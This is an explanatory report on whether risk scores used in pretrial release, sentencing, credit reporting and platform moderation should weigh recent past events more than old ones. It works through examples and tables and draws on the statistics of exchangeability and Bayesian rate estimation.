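# Exchangeability and recency in risk scores: when the timing of past events should matter

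## What does it mean for a risk score to use or ignore the timing of past events?

A risk score is a number that indicates how likely a person is to experience some event in the near future, such as a missed loan payment, a fall in a hospital ward or a new arrest. Most risk scores are simple. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) describes them as rule-based algorithms that assign points from a reference table and add them up, which a person can do by hand. Lenders, hospitals and criminal courts use them. The idea is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022) traces it back at least to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points based on their criminal history and demographics and used the total to estimate their chances of succeeding on parole.

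These scores are based largely on past behaviour, such as convictions. Some give a conviction the same points whether it is six months or thirty years old, while others give fewer points for the older one, or none. Giving the same points amounts to assuming that the order of a person's past events doesn't help predict what comes next, which is roughly what statisticians mean by *exchangeability*. That assumption is reasonable only where people stay much the same over the years.

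### From a record to a decision

Here, *scoring rule* means a fixed recipe that turns facts about a person into points and a risk level. Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcome is known. They want such a formula to be "proper", which means that the correct probabilities get the best expected grade, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains.

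One example of a scoring rule is the checklist hospitals use to assess a patient's risk of falling. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a clinician uses the checklist to mark which risk factors a patient has, each of which adds a whole number of points. Fixed cut-offs sort the total into low, medium or high risk, and the category determines what staff do, such as how often they check on the patient. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the answer to one item and each w is the number of points that item carries. The paper adds that many widely used tools of this kind were developed from clinical reasoning rather than data. So if an item ignores dates, that doesn't prove anyone tested whether dates matter.

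In criminal justice, the record is mostly a list of past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Courts use scoring rules soon after arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah all use the Public Safety Assessment statewide for this decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the assessment, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that courts run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year and that the final decision stays with the judge. Courts use scoring rules again at sentencing. The Robina Institute's *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook* (2015), a survey of 18 American sentencing-guideline systems, notes that 60% of felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties in 2009 had at least one prior conviction, so the way a system treats old convictions affects most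 of the people it sentences. Many people also have their record checked when they apply for work. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Providing Another Chance*, found that most background checks take too little account of the time an applicant has spent in the community without a new conviction.

### Early and Late

Suppose two people, Early and Late, each had one court date a year for ten years, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 years ago. Each missed three. Early missed the three oldest dates and has attended all seven since. Late attended the first seven and then missed the three most recent. A missed date is a *failure to appear* as APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* fact sheet (2020) defines it, meaning that the person did not come to a pretrial hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar.

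The table shows what the common types of item make of these two records. The two-year and five-year periods are only for illustration.

| Type of item | Example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count item | Number of missed dates | 3 | 3 |
| Ever item | Any missed date? | Yes | Yes |
| Look-back window | Missed dates in the past two years | 0 | 2 |
| Time since last event | Years since the latest missed date | 7.5 | 0.5 |
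| Decay weight | Each miss loses half its weight every two years | 0.16 | 1.86 |
| Gap rule | Misses drop out after five years without a new one | 0 | 3 |

Whether a score uses timing can decide what happens to a person. For example, a toy scoring rule might give one point per missed date, with 0 points as low risk, 1 or 2 as medium, and 3 or more as high. If the rule counts missed dates over a lifetime, Early and Late are both high risk. If it counts only those in the last two years, Early is low risk and Late is medium.

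Counts and ever items never go down. If Late misses nothing more in the next two years, the count will still be 3 and the ever item will still be "yes", but the two-year window will have fallen to 0. The ever item also ignores the number of events, so someone with one miss gets the same "yes" as someone with ten. Time since the last event, by contrast, ignores everything before the most recent event, so it gives Late the same value as a person whose only miss in ten years happened six months ago.

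With a two-year window, a miss 1.9 years ago counts in full, but a miss 2.1 years ago doesn't count at all. Some rules soften this cutoff by giving events outside the window fewer points instead of none. The length of the window also matters, since a ten-year window would give Early and Late 3 points each and so, for these two, would be the same as a count. A decay weight avoids the cutoff by shrinking smoothly as a miss gets older. If the weight halves every two years, Late's three misses are worth about 0.84, 0.59 and 0.42, and Early's three together are worth less than any one of Late's.

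A gap rule depends on the person's conduct as well as on elapsed time. In Washington State sentencing, most convictions for the lowest class of felony stop counting once the person has gone five consecutive years without a new conviction, according to the Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Criminal History Score Wash-Out Periods* (2022). If someone missed court dates 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5 years ago, a five-year gap rule counts all four because the person has never gone five years without a miss, while a two-year look-back window counts only the most recent. Sentencing commissions use "decay" for a hard cut-off. The Robina Institute defines a decay policy as one under which a conviction stops counting after a set period whether or not the person has stayed out of trouble. This report calls that a look-back window and uses "decay weight" only for weights that decline smoothly with time.

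To make the two records easy to compare, the example gives Early and Late the same number of court dates, spread evenly over the same years. Real records rarely match this closely. If Early had faced no court dates in the last seven years, a judge could learn very little from the lack of recent misses.

### Exchangeability, informally

In the records below, M is a missed date and A is an attended one, with the oldest first. Early's record is MMMAAAAAAA and Late's is AAAAAAAMMM. These are two of the 120 ways to arrange three misses among ten dates. Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering a person's past events would not change the probability assigned to the record, so all 120 arrangements are equally likely. A rule that gives Early and Late the same score treats the difference in order between their records as irrelevant.

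A coin with an unknown bias makes the assumption plausible. If ten tosses give three heads, the three heads help you to estimate the bias, but it makes no difference whether they came first or last. The tosses need not be uninformative about each other. A run of heads should raise your estimate for the next toss, and in the same way a person's misses can raise the estimate for the next court date under exchangeability. What the assumption rules out is that it matters *when* they happened. It also has to cover the date that the court is trying to predict: the eleventh date must be one more toss of the same coin. If the coin's bias drifts over the years, the latest tosses are the better guide to the next one, and Early and Late should no longer get the same score. (De Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory, makes the link between exchangeable events and the coin exact.)

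Designers can write a count item without believing any of this. The court's database may lack reliable dates, or the designers may have wanted a tool that a clerk can score in two minutes. But the score, and its consequences for Early and Late, are the same as if the designers did believe it.

### Prediction, fairness and desert

People arguing about old records tend to mix up three questions that need different kinds of answers: whether the timing of past events helps predict the outcome, whether using timing treats groups fairly, and whether an old act should count at all.

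Whether timing predicts is a question of fact. You could test it by following a hundred people with Early's record and a hundred with Late's, and checking whether the second group missed more of their next court dates. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that nobody can observe a person's risk of reoffending. Analysts infer it from things they can observe. COMPAS, a widely used commercial score, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Any such test therefore shows only whether timing predicts a recorded outcome, and the record depends on police and courts as well as on the person.

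A rule that predicts better overall can still shift mistakes from one group to another, for example if one group's records are mostly old and another's mostly recent. More data will reveal such a shift, but data alone can't determine how much is acceptable. Jacobs and Wallach make a related distinction between disputes over how to measure something everyone understands the same way and disputes over what "fair" means. They regard the second kind as disputes about values and want people to argue them openly as such instead of hiding them in the mathematics.

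Whether an old act should count at all is a moral and legal question, and people disagree about the purpose of a criminal record. The Robina Institute sets out two justifications for punishing repeat offenders more: past convictions are a proxy for risk, and repeat offenders are more to blame. As a conviction ages, these justifications can lead to different conclusions about whether to count it. When Minnesota's sentencing commission first wrote its guidelines, it chose to disregard very old felonies on the ground that someone with three felony sentences in five years is more culpable than someone with three in twenty. The Robina Institute observes that later research confirmed the importance of crime-free years but measured reoffending, not blame. The research therefore supports Minnesota's rule, but not the commission's reason for it.

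*Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes retributivists as holding that punishment should be based on what a person did, not on predictions. Evidence that a conviction has lost its predictive value should therefore matter little to them. The paper also quotes two statisticians at the opposite extreme, who would happily include shoe size in a score if it predicted reoffending. On their view, improving prediction is reason enough to include the dates of past events.

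### AUC, calibration and false positive rate

Three measures of performance appear often in the evidence on timing, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose 100 people have Early's record and 10 of them miss their next court date, while 100 people have Late's record and 50 of them miss theirs.

The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, 0.5 means that the score cannot tell the two apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. In the example, a lifetime count gives everyone 3, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. A two-year window gives an AUC of 0.74. Of the 8,400 possible pairs of a person who misses and a person who attends, it ranks 4,500 correctly, 500 wrongly, and ties on 3,400. The AUC depends only on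 ranks, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, and dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged.

A risk score is *calibrated* when its predicted rates match the observed rates. If 200 people have a predicted risk of 30%, about 60 of them should go on to miss, and in the example exactly 60 do. A count-based score that gives everyone 30% is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is a score that uses timing to give 10% to people like Early and 50% to people like Late. Calibration alone cannot distinguish a score that uses timing well from one that ignores it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that a score can stay calibrated while giving low-risk and high-risk people the average risk of the combined group.

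The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flagged as high risk. If the court flags everyone with a miss in the past two years, it flags 50 of the 140 people who attend, a rate of 36%. The measure became famous through the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had put 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) in the higher-risk range. Yet the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rearrest rate in both groups.

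Long argues that ProPublica was wrong to take the gap as evidence of bias. The overall rearrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When rates differ like this, a calibrated score with a single cut-off will generally produce unequal false positive rates. To equalise the false positive rates, a court would have to detain white defendants at scores at which it released black defendants.

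Timing can produce the same pattern. Suppose the 200 people are split evenly between two neighbourhoods, North with 80 records like Late's and 20 like Early's, and South with the reverse. Flagging people with recent misses gives a false positive rate of 69% in North (40 of 58) and 12% in South (10 of 82), even though a recent miss carries the same 50% risk in both places. Using the lifetime count removes that gap because everyone gets the same score of 30%. That score is perfectly calibrated for the whole city, but 42 of the 100 people in North miss their next date and only 18 of the 100 in South do, so it is too low for North and too high for South.

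## How do scoring rules in use treat old and recent events?

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) counts convictions no matter how old they are, but it cuts the points for a missed court date by at least half after two years. Courts fill in nine items and get three results: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failure to appear (FTA), a score on the same scale for the risk of a new arrest before the case ends, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

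The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, reported in 2016 that researchers had chosen the items using records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. The points in APPR's 2020 fact sheet are the same as in the original formula.

### The PSA item by item

| Item | How it treats time | FTA points | New-arrest points | Violent-arrest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | Present fact | – | 22 or younger: 2 | – |
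| Current offence is violent | Present fact | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | Present fact | – | – | 1 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Present fact | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Ever item | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Ever item | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | Ever item | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | Lifetime count, capped | – | One or two: 1; three or more: 2 | One or two: 1; three or more: 2 |
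| FTAs in the past two years | Look-back window, capped | One: 2; two or more: 4 | One: 1; two or more: 2 | – |
| Any FTA older than two years | Ever item | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Ever item | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second table converts the totals to the 1 to 6 scales. For violent arrests, the court sees only the flag, which appears when the total reaches 4 points.

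| Scaled score | FTA points | New-arrest points | Violent-arrest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 4 (flag) |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 | 6 or 7 (flag) |

A 55-year-old who served a year in prison for a violent felony at 25 and has stayed out of court since gets 4 points on the new-arrest scale: 1 for the felony, 1 for the violence and 2 for the incarceration. Those 4 points convert to a score of 3. A 55-year-old with no convictions who missed court in two separate cases last month gets 2 points, which convert to a score of 2. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a violent felony and a missed hearing are very different events. But the felony would have added the same 4 points if it had happened last year.

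Missed court dates count for less after two years, and whether they still count at all depends on the outcome being predicted. For its first two years, a single FTA adds 2 points on the FTA scale and 1 on the new-arrest scale. After that, it adds 1 point on the FTA scale and none on the new-arrest scale. It never affects the violence flag. According to APPR, the points reflect how strongly each item is related to each outcome. This implies that older FTAs helped predict missed dates but did too little to improve the prediction of arrests to earn a point.

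The pending-charge item gives recent events more weight without using a date. It adds 3 points on the new-arrest scale, more than any other item, and most pending charges are fairly recent because courts eventually close their cases. However, a case that stayed open because the defendant missed court can still count as pending years later.

Courts can't adjust any of this, because APPR's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) requires users to leave the nine items, their points and the conversion to scaled scores unchanged. A county that wanted convictions to lapse after ten years would have to use a different tool. A county does control the consequences of a score. As APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains, each local system writes its own matrix matching scores to release conditions, so a change of one level may alter those conditions a great deal in one place and not at all in another.

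### Early and Late on the FTA scale

Suppose Early's ten court dates were each for a separate case, and so were Late's. The courts dismissed all the old cases, so neither person has a conviction or a pending charge. Police have just arrested both.

Early's three misses are 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 years old. Together they add the single point for FTAs older than two years, which converts to a score of 2. Late has two misses from the past two years, worth 4 points, and one older miss, worth 1. The total of 5 converts to a score of 5. On the new-arrest scale, Early scores 1 and Late scores 2.

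If Late misses no more court dates, Late's FTA score will fall to 4 in six months, when the middle miss becomes more than two years old. In eighteen months the last miss will also be that old, and Late will score 2, the same as Early. Neither can return to 1, because the point for older FTAs is permanent.

Scores can drop sharply at the two-year line. The table shows the scores of a person over 22, with no convictions and no other charges pending, who missed two hearings, in separate cases, on the same morning. It compares the scores if the next arrest comes 23 or 25 months later, assuming that both cases have closed by then.

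| | Arrest after 23 months | Arrest after 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| Points for recent FTAs | 4 | 0 |
| Points for older FTAs | 0 | 1 |
| FTA score | 4 | 2 |
| New-arrest points | 2 | 0 |
| New-arrest score | 2 | 1 |

The person loses three of four FTA points in two months, possibly without having had a court date in that time. A decay weight that halved every two years would have shrunk by about 6% over those two months.

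How far the score falls depends on the rest of the record, because the conversion table gives some point totals the same score. If the same person also had a prior conviction and a pending charge, the points would fall from 6 to 3, but the score would fall only from 5 to 4. If the only addition were instead one much older FTA, the points would fall from 5 to 1 and the score from 5 to 2.

The window runs back from the date of the current arrest, not the date of the court hearing or the assessment. If staff don't know the arrest date, they use the date they complete the assessment. Delays in processing a case therefore don't normally move an FTA outside the window, but a later arrest can.

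### What counts as an event

The points depend on what staff count as a failure to appear (FTA), which APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines. The missed hearing must have prompted a warrant or similar response and concerned an offence that could carry jail or prison time.

A warrant doesn't count if the judge cancels it the same day, but it does if the judge cancels it a week later. A failure to appear (FTA) on a summons that may never have arrived also counts, as long as the warrant appears in the records. Staff may not use self-reported information in the score, so if a defendant says in an interview that they were in hospital at the time, staff still count the FTA. They can pass the explanation on to the judge. They make an exception, and leave out the FTA, if they can confirm that the person was in jail or prison that day.

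These rules matter more than they might seem to for a score that uses dates, because time reduces the effect of an error but doesn't remove it. An FTA that resulted from a lost letter adds 2 points to the defendant's score for two years and, unless a court vacates or expunges the case, 1 point for life after that.

Under the manual's rules, some single occasions also count as several events. Staff count FTAs by case, so a person who missed hearings in two cases on one morning has two FTAs, even if both were before the same judge at the same time and the judge issued only one warrant. But two warrants for one missed hearing in one case count as one FTA. Staff count violent convictions by charge, so a single fight that led to convictions on two violent charges counts as two prior violent convictions.

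Local charging practice also affects the scores. If a 30-year-old with no record misses a hearing and police arrest them on the warrant, usually the only change is one recent FTA, which gives an FTA score of 3 and a new-arrest score of 2. But some prosecutors charge the missed hearing as a separate crime, sometimes called bail jumping. The original case then becomes a pending charge, and the scores rise to 4 and 3.

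Staff classify a conviction under the law in force when the court entered it. If a state has since downgraded a felony to a misdemeanour, the old conviction still counts as a felony. Incarceration means a single sentence of at least 14 days, however much of it the person served. Someone sentenced to 20 days and released after 10 for good behaviour gets the 2 points, but someone with several shorter sentences that add up to more than 14 days doesn't. Juvenile records don't count, so the "lifetime" in these items starts with a person's adult record.

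Courts don't all follow the same edition of these rules. APPR's announcement of the *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) lists the same-day exception and the counting of FTAs by case among the new edition's clarifications, but lets places that had already validated the PSA locally keep using the 2020 rules. Two counties with the same point table can therefore count the same day's events differently.

### Other pretrial tools

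Ohio's pretrial tool has the same 24-month cut-off as the PSA but gives no points for older FTA warrants. The score sheet in the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System* (2014) gives 1 point for one FTA warrant in the past 24 months and 2 points for two or more, so Early scores 0 on this item and Late scores 2. The same sheet gives a point for three or more prior jail incarcerations, with no time limit, and a point for a first arrest before age 32, which later good conduct cannot remove.

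Virginia's tool, by contrast, counts FTAs without a time window. Campbell, Henning and colleagues (2022) tested it in Oregon, where some counties had borrowed it, in *The Pretrial Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Checklist*. They describe an item that adds 2 points for two or more FTAs, while every other item is worth 1. Early and Late both get the 2 points.

Other Oregon counties use the Public Safety Checklist, which the state built for people on probation or parole. According to Campbell and colleagues, the checklist includes the number of prior arrests for violent, property and other crimes, as well as whether the person had an arrest of each type in the last five years. An arrest therefore counts for less after five years, but it still counts. The checklist also has items with no time limit, such as whether the person has any prior theft conviction. Several items act in combination,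 so it is hard to tell how much an old arrest affects a particular person's score.

### Time limits in sentencing

Sentencing rules tend to have longer windows than pretrial tools, and unlike the PSA, many of them let convictions expire. The US federal guidelines give 3 points for each earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months, 2 for a shorter one of at least 60 days, and 1 for most other sentences, with at most 4 points from these one-point sentences. The total determines which of six criminal-history categories the defendant falls into. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025) counts a sentence of more than 13 months if the judge imposed it within 15 years before the new offence began, or if the person was in prison for it at any time in those 15 years. Other adult sentences count only if the judge imposed them within ten years before the new offence began.

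Under the two time limits, an older sentence can still count when a newer one no longer does. Suppose a person starts committing a federal crime in January 2026. A five-year sentence imposed in June 2006 that kept them in prison until June 2011 still adds 3 points, while a twelve-month sentence imposed in 2015 adds none.

A return to prison can also extend the life of a sentence. If someone gets twelve months, leaves on parole, breaks its conditions and goes back for six more, the guidelines add the two terms together. The 18-month total moves the sentence from the ten-year limit to the 15-year limit, and the clock now starts at the last release. The guidelines also add a point if someone with at least 7 points commits the new offence while still on probation, on parole or under another criminal sentence. This works much like the PSA's pending-charge item. (Until 2010 the guidelines also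 had separate points for offending soon after release.)

The end of the window can also be disputed. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Josey (3d Cir. September 2025)* (2025) describes a man convicted of failing to update his sex-offender registration. His three original sentences were more than ten years older than that offence. But they were within ten years of a separate registration violation in 2018, which the trial court treated as the start of the new offence, so all three counted towards his score. The issue on appeal was whether such related conduct can change the offence's start date.

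The time limits also don't apply to the guidelines' provisions for armed career criminals and for repeat sex offenders against minors, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Criminal History* (2026). A conviction too old to add a point to the ordinary score can therefore still trigger a much heavier sentence. None of the seven headings in the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, concerns criminal history.

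Of the 18 systems in the Robina Institute's 2015 survey, including the federal one, nine limited how long convictions count and nine counted them forever. The most common limit was ten years. In practice, many convictions count for considerably longer, because most systems start the period only when the whole sentence is over, including probation or supervision after prison.

Minnesota's rule can keep a conviction on the score longer when the punishment was lighter. Felonies there drop out 15 years after the sentence ends. The average prison sentence in 2013 was nearly four years, so a typical conviction that led to prison counted for about 19 years. Probation for drug offences averaged seven years, so a typical drug conviction that led to probation counted for about 22. Delaware avoids this by counting from sentencing for people on probation and from release for people in prison. This also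 means that years in prison, when a person has little opportunity to commit a new crime outside, don't count as crime-free.

Gap rules differ in how a new conviction affects whether older ones count. A person might have three felonies from 5, 12 and 30 years ago, each with a short sentence. Michigan counts backwards from the current offence until it reaches a gap of at least ten years. The felonies from 5 and 12 years ago count, but the oldest does not, because it came 18 years before the next one. With another felony 21 years ago, no gap would reach ten years and all four would count. The District of Columbia has a ten-year window, but a single felony inside it revives every earlier one, so all three count there, the oldest possibly with less weight.

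Washington's gap rule also depends on the seriousness of the old crime. According to the Sentencing Guidelines Commission, the period is five years for the lowest class of felony and ten for the middle class, while felonies in the most serious class and felony sex offences always count. The period starts at release or, if there was no confinement, at sentencing.

A gap rule needs more information than a window, since someone has to establish what the person did in between. Minnesota began with a crime-free period and later switched to a plain window because it was easier to administer. But the window's 15 years run from the end of a sentence, and the Robina Institute found that Minnesota had no consistent process for recording that date.

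### Credit reports and online platforms

In US consumer credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit bureaus from reporting most negative information, such as unpaid debts, after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. For a debt that went to collection, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower first fell behind. A lender whose scoring rule relies on the bureau's report therefore can't give any weight to an older default, even if it would help predict future ones. The limits don't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more or jobs paying $75,000 or more. They also don't cover criminal convictions, which can stay on a background report indefinitely.

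Online platforms often use much shorter periods. Under the policy YouTube announced in 2019, a strike for breaking its content rules expires after 90 days, and a user who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the channel. Someone who got a strike every 50 days would collect about seven a year but never have more than two active at once, and so would never lose the channel under this rule.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider timing but does not specify the period. Article 23 covers users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and people who frequently submit unfounded complaints. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 23*, a platform deciding whether to suspend someone must consider the circumstances of the case, including the number of offending items "within a given time frame" and their share of everything the person submitted.

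| System | When an old event loses weight | Start of the clock | What doesn't expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | FTAs fall to 1 or 0 points after two years | The missed date | Convictions, incarceration, one point for any old FTA |
| Ohio pretrial tool | FTA warrants drop out after 24 months | The warrant | Prior jail incarcerations |
| US federal guidelines | 15 years for sentences over 13 months, 10 for most others | Last release for long sentences, sentencing for others | Convictions under some special provisions |
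| Minnesota | 15 years for felonies, 10 for misdemeanours | End of sentence | – |
| Delaware | After 10 crime-free years | Release, or sentencing for probation | The two most serious felony classes |
| Michigan | After a gap of 10 years between offences | End of sentence | – |
| Washington | After 5 or 10 conviction-free years | Release or sentencing | The most serious felony class, felony sex offences |
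| US credit reports | 7 years for most items, 10 for bankruptcies | The default or bankruptcy | Convictions |
| YouTube | 90 days | The strike | – |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform sets the time frame | – | – |

Article 23 is the only rule in the table that takes into account how often the person could have offended and didn't. Five illegal posts in a month are half the posts of an account that posted ten times, but only 0.05% of the posts of one that posted ten thousand times. Statisticians call this denominator the *time at risk*, meaning the time, or number of occasions, in which the event could have happened and been recorded. For missed court dates, it is the number of hearings the person had to attend. Late missed both hearings in the last two years and gets 4 points from the PSA for them. Someone who missed two of forty hearings in those two years, across many different cases,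 would get the same 4 points.

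## When does a count say everything the past can tell?

If a person's past events are exchangeable, the number of events on record and the number of chances for one to occur are enough to predict the next event. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic* because it keeps all the information in the record about the quantity they want to estimate. Most count items keep only the number of events.

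### De Finetti's theorem

Write X₁ for the outcome of a person's first court date, X₂ for the second and so on, with 1 for a miss and 0 for an attended date. A record of n dates is exchangeable if, for every list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X_σ(1) = x₁, …, X_σ(n) = xₙ).

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n outcomes are exchangeable for every n.

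The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s what such sequences must look like. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem for yes-or-no events. For any infinite exchangeable sequence there is exactly one probability distribution μ, over the numbers from 0 to 1, such that every record with k misses in n dates has the probability

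∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

This formula describes a coin with an unknown bias. We draw a number p from μ, then toss a coin that lands on "miss" with probability p, once for each date. The integral averages over the possible values of p. In a risk score, p is the person's *propensity*, and μ, which statisticians call the prior, describes how propensities vary among people before the court looks at anyone's record.

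The theorem shows that anyone who treats the order of events as uninformative is predicting as if people had fixed propensities, but it doesn't prove that people have them. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that de Finetti meant exchangeability to describe what an observer knows, not a physical property of the events. A clerk who has only a list of hearings might reasonably treat Early's ten dates as exchangeable, but a lawyer who knows that Early stopped drinking seven years ago would not.

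### Why the order drops out

Given a propensity p, Early's record MMMAAAAAAA has probability p × p × p × (1 − p)⁷, and Late's record AAAAAAAMMM has probability (1 − p)⁷ × p × p × p. Both equal p³(1 − p)⁷, whatever p is.

By Bayes' rule, the updated weight on each possible p is its prior weight multiplied by p³(1 − p)⁷, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The multiplier is the same for Early and Late, so the updated weights are too. Once p is fixed, the tosses are independent, so the record affects the prediction for the next date only through these weights. The predicted chance of a miss is the average of p under the updated weights, which depends on the record only through the number of misses, 3, and the number of dates, 10.

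To get an actual number, we need a prior. A convenient choice is the beta family, and Beta(1,4) has a density proportional to (1 − p)³ and a mean of 20%. Multiplying by p³(1 − p)⁷ gives p³(1 − p)¹⁰, which is the shape of a Beta(4,11) distribution. Its mean is 4/15, so Early and Late both have a 27% chance of missing their next date. In general, the estimate after k misses in n dates is

(1 + k)/(5 + n).

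The prior works like five extra dates, one of them missed, which pull the raw rate of 30% down towards 20%.

A different prior would give a different number, but both people would still get the same one. Suppose half of defendants miss 10% of their dates and the other half miss 50%. Someone who misses three of ten dates then has a 67% chance of belonging to the second group and a 37% chance of missing the next date. These probabilities are the same for Early, Late and the other 118 arrangements.

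With the Beta(1,4) prior, the estimated chance of missing the next hearing is 3/7, or 43%, for someone who missed two hearings out of two, and 3/45, or 7%, for someone who missed two out of forty. Exchangeability therefore doesn't justify using the number of misses without the number of hearings. It also doesn't justify an item that records only whether someone has ever missed a hearing, since one miss in ten hearings gives an estimate of 13% and ten misses in ten give 73%.

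Attended dates also have to lower the estimate. Before the first date, the estimate is 20%. A miss raises it to 2/6, or 33%, and an attended date lowers it to 1/6, or 17%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to 20%. Fortini and Petrone note that for every exchangeable sequence, the expected value of the next estimate equals the current one. A lifetime count of misses never falls, so it can't track the estimate on its own.

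They also point out that predictions can depend only on the count of past events without the events being exchangeable. Suppose the chance of a miss is 20% on the first date, 40% on the second if the person missed the first, and 10% if they attended it. A miss followed by an attended date has probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The reverse has probability 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Because these probabilities differ, the events aren't exchangeable, even if every later prediction uses only the count. Exchangeability requires the next two outcomes to always be equally likely in either order.

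### Events that can happen at any time

Court dates are separate occasions, but an arrest can happen on any day. For arrests, the natural version of a fixed propensity is a constant rate of λ events a year, and a length of time, T, replaces the number of occasions.

At a constant rate, the chance of going g years without an event is e^(−λg). A record of n events in T years consists of n + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first event and the one after the last. Multiplying their probabilities adds up the gaps in the exponent, and the gaps always add up to T. Each event also contributes a factor of λ. So the whole record has the likelihood

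λⁿe^(−λT).

The dates of the events have disappeared, because moving an event lengthens one gap and shortens the next by the same amount. T remains, so a year without events is still evidence about the rate, whether it comes before, between or after the events.

For a rate, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) and a mean of a/b. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives λ^(a+n−1)e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, and the expected rate is

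(a + n)/(b + T).

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* events and *b* years to the record. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the expected rate before seeing the record is 0.5 events a year. After three events in six years, the expected rate is (1 + 3)/(2 + 6) = 4/8, which is still 0.5 a year.

T has to be time at risk, so if the person spent three of those six years in prison, T is 3 and the expected rate is 4/5, or 0.8 a year.

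A lifetime count alone is the wrong summary even when dates carry no information, because it ignores how long each person could have been arrested. Take two people with three arrests each. One is 20 and has been an adult for two years, and the other is 60 and has been an adult for 42. If neither has been in prison, their expected rates are 4/4 and 4/44, or 1 and 0.09 arrests a year. The first rate is eleven times the second, but a count item gives both people the same points. An item for age, like the PSA's, recovers only some of the difference.

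Some scores do divide the count by time. *The Community Triage Risk Assessment Scale (Community TRAS)* (Raudino, Corben and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool built from the records of 39,153 people on supervised community sentences in New South Wales. Within two years, 42% of them returned to prison or supervision with a new conviction. One of the tool's inputs is the Copas rate, which combines the number of previous sanctions with the time between the first sanction and the current one.

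That is closer to the right summary than a bare count, but it measures time from the first sanction, not from when the person was first at risk. A similar rate for missed court dates would cover 9.5 years for Early and only 2.5 for Late, so Late would look almost four times as risky. Under exchangeability that is a mistake, because both had ten court dates over the same ten years, and the rate leaves out the seven dates Late attended before first missing one. If recent events do predict more, though, it happens to be useful that the mistake makes Late look riskier than Early.

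### Why risk falls when nobody changes

The person with three events in six years had an expected rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose the person then spends six more years at risk without an event. The count is still 3, but T is now 12, so the expected rate falls to 4/14, or about 0.29 a year. The model assumes that the person's true rate has been the same throughout and that the dates of events carry no information. The estimate still falls because six more years without an event are evidence that the rate was lower than it first appeared.

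The same thing happens in a population. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison, half with a rate of 0.1 arrests a year and half with a rate of 1, and nobody's rate ever changes.

| Years since release | Low-rate people still clean | High-rate people still clean | Chance that a person still clean is arrested in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 36% |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 25% |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 13% |
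| 6 | 274 | 1 | 10% |

The risk among people who remain arrest-free falls by almost three-quarters, even though nobody reformed. It falls because most of the high-rate people were arrested and left the group.

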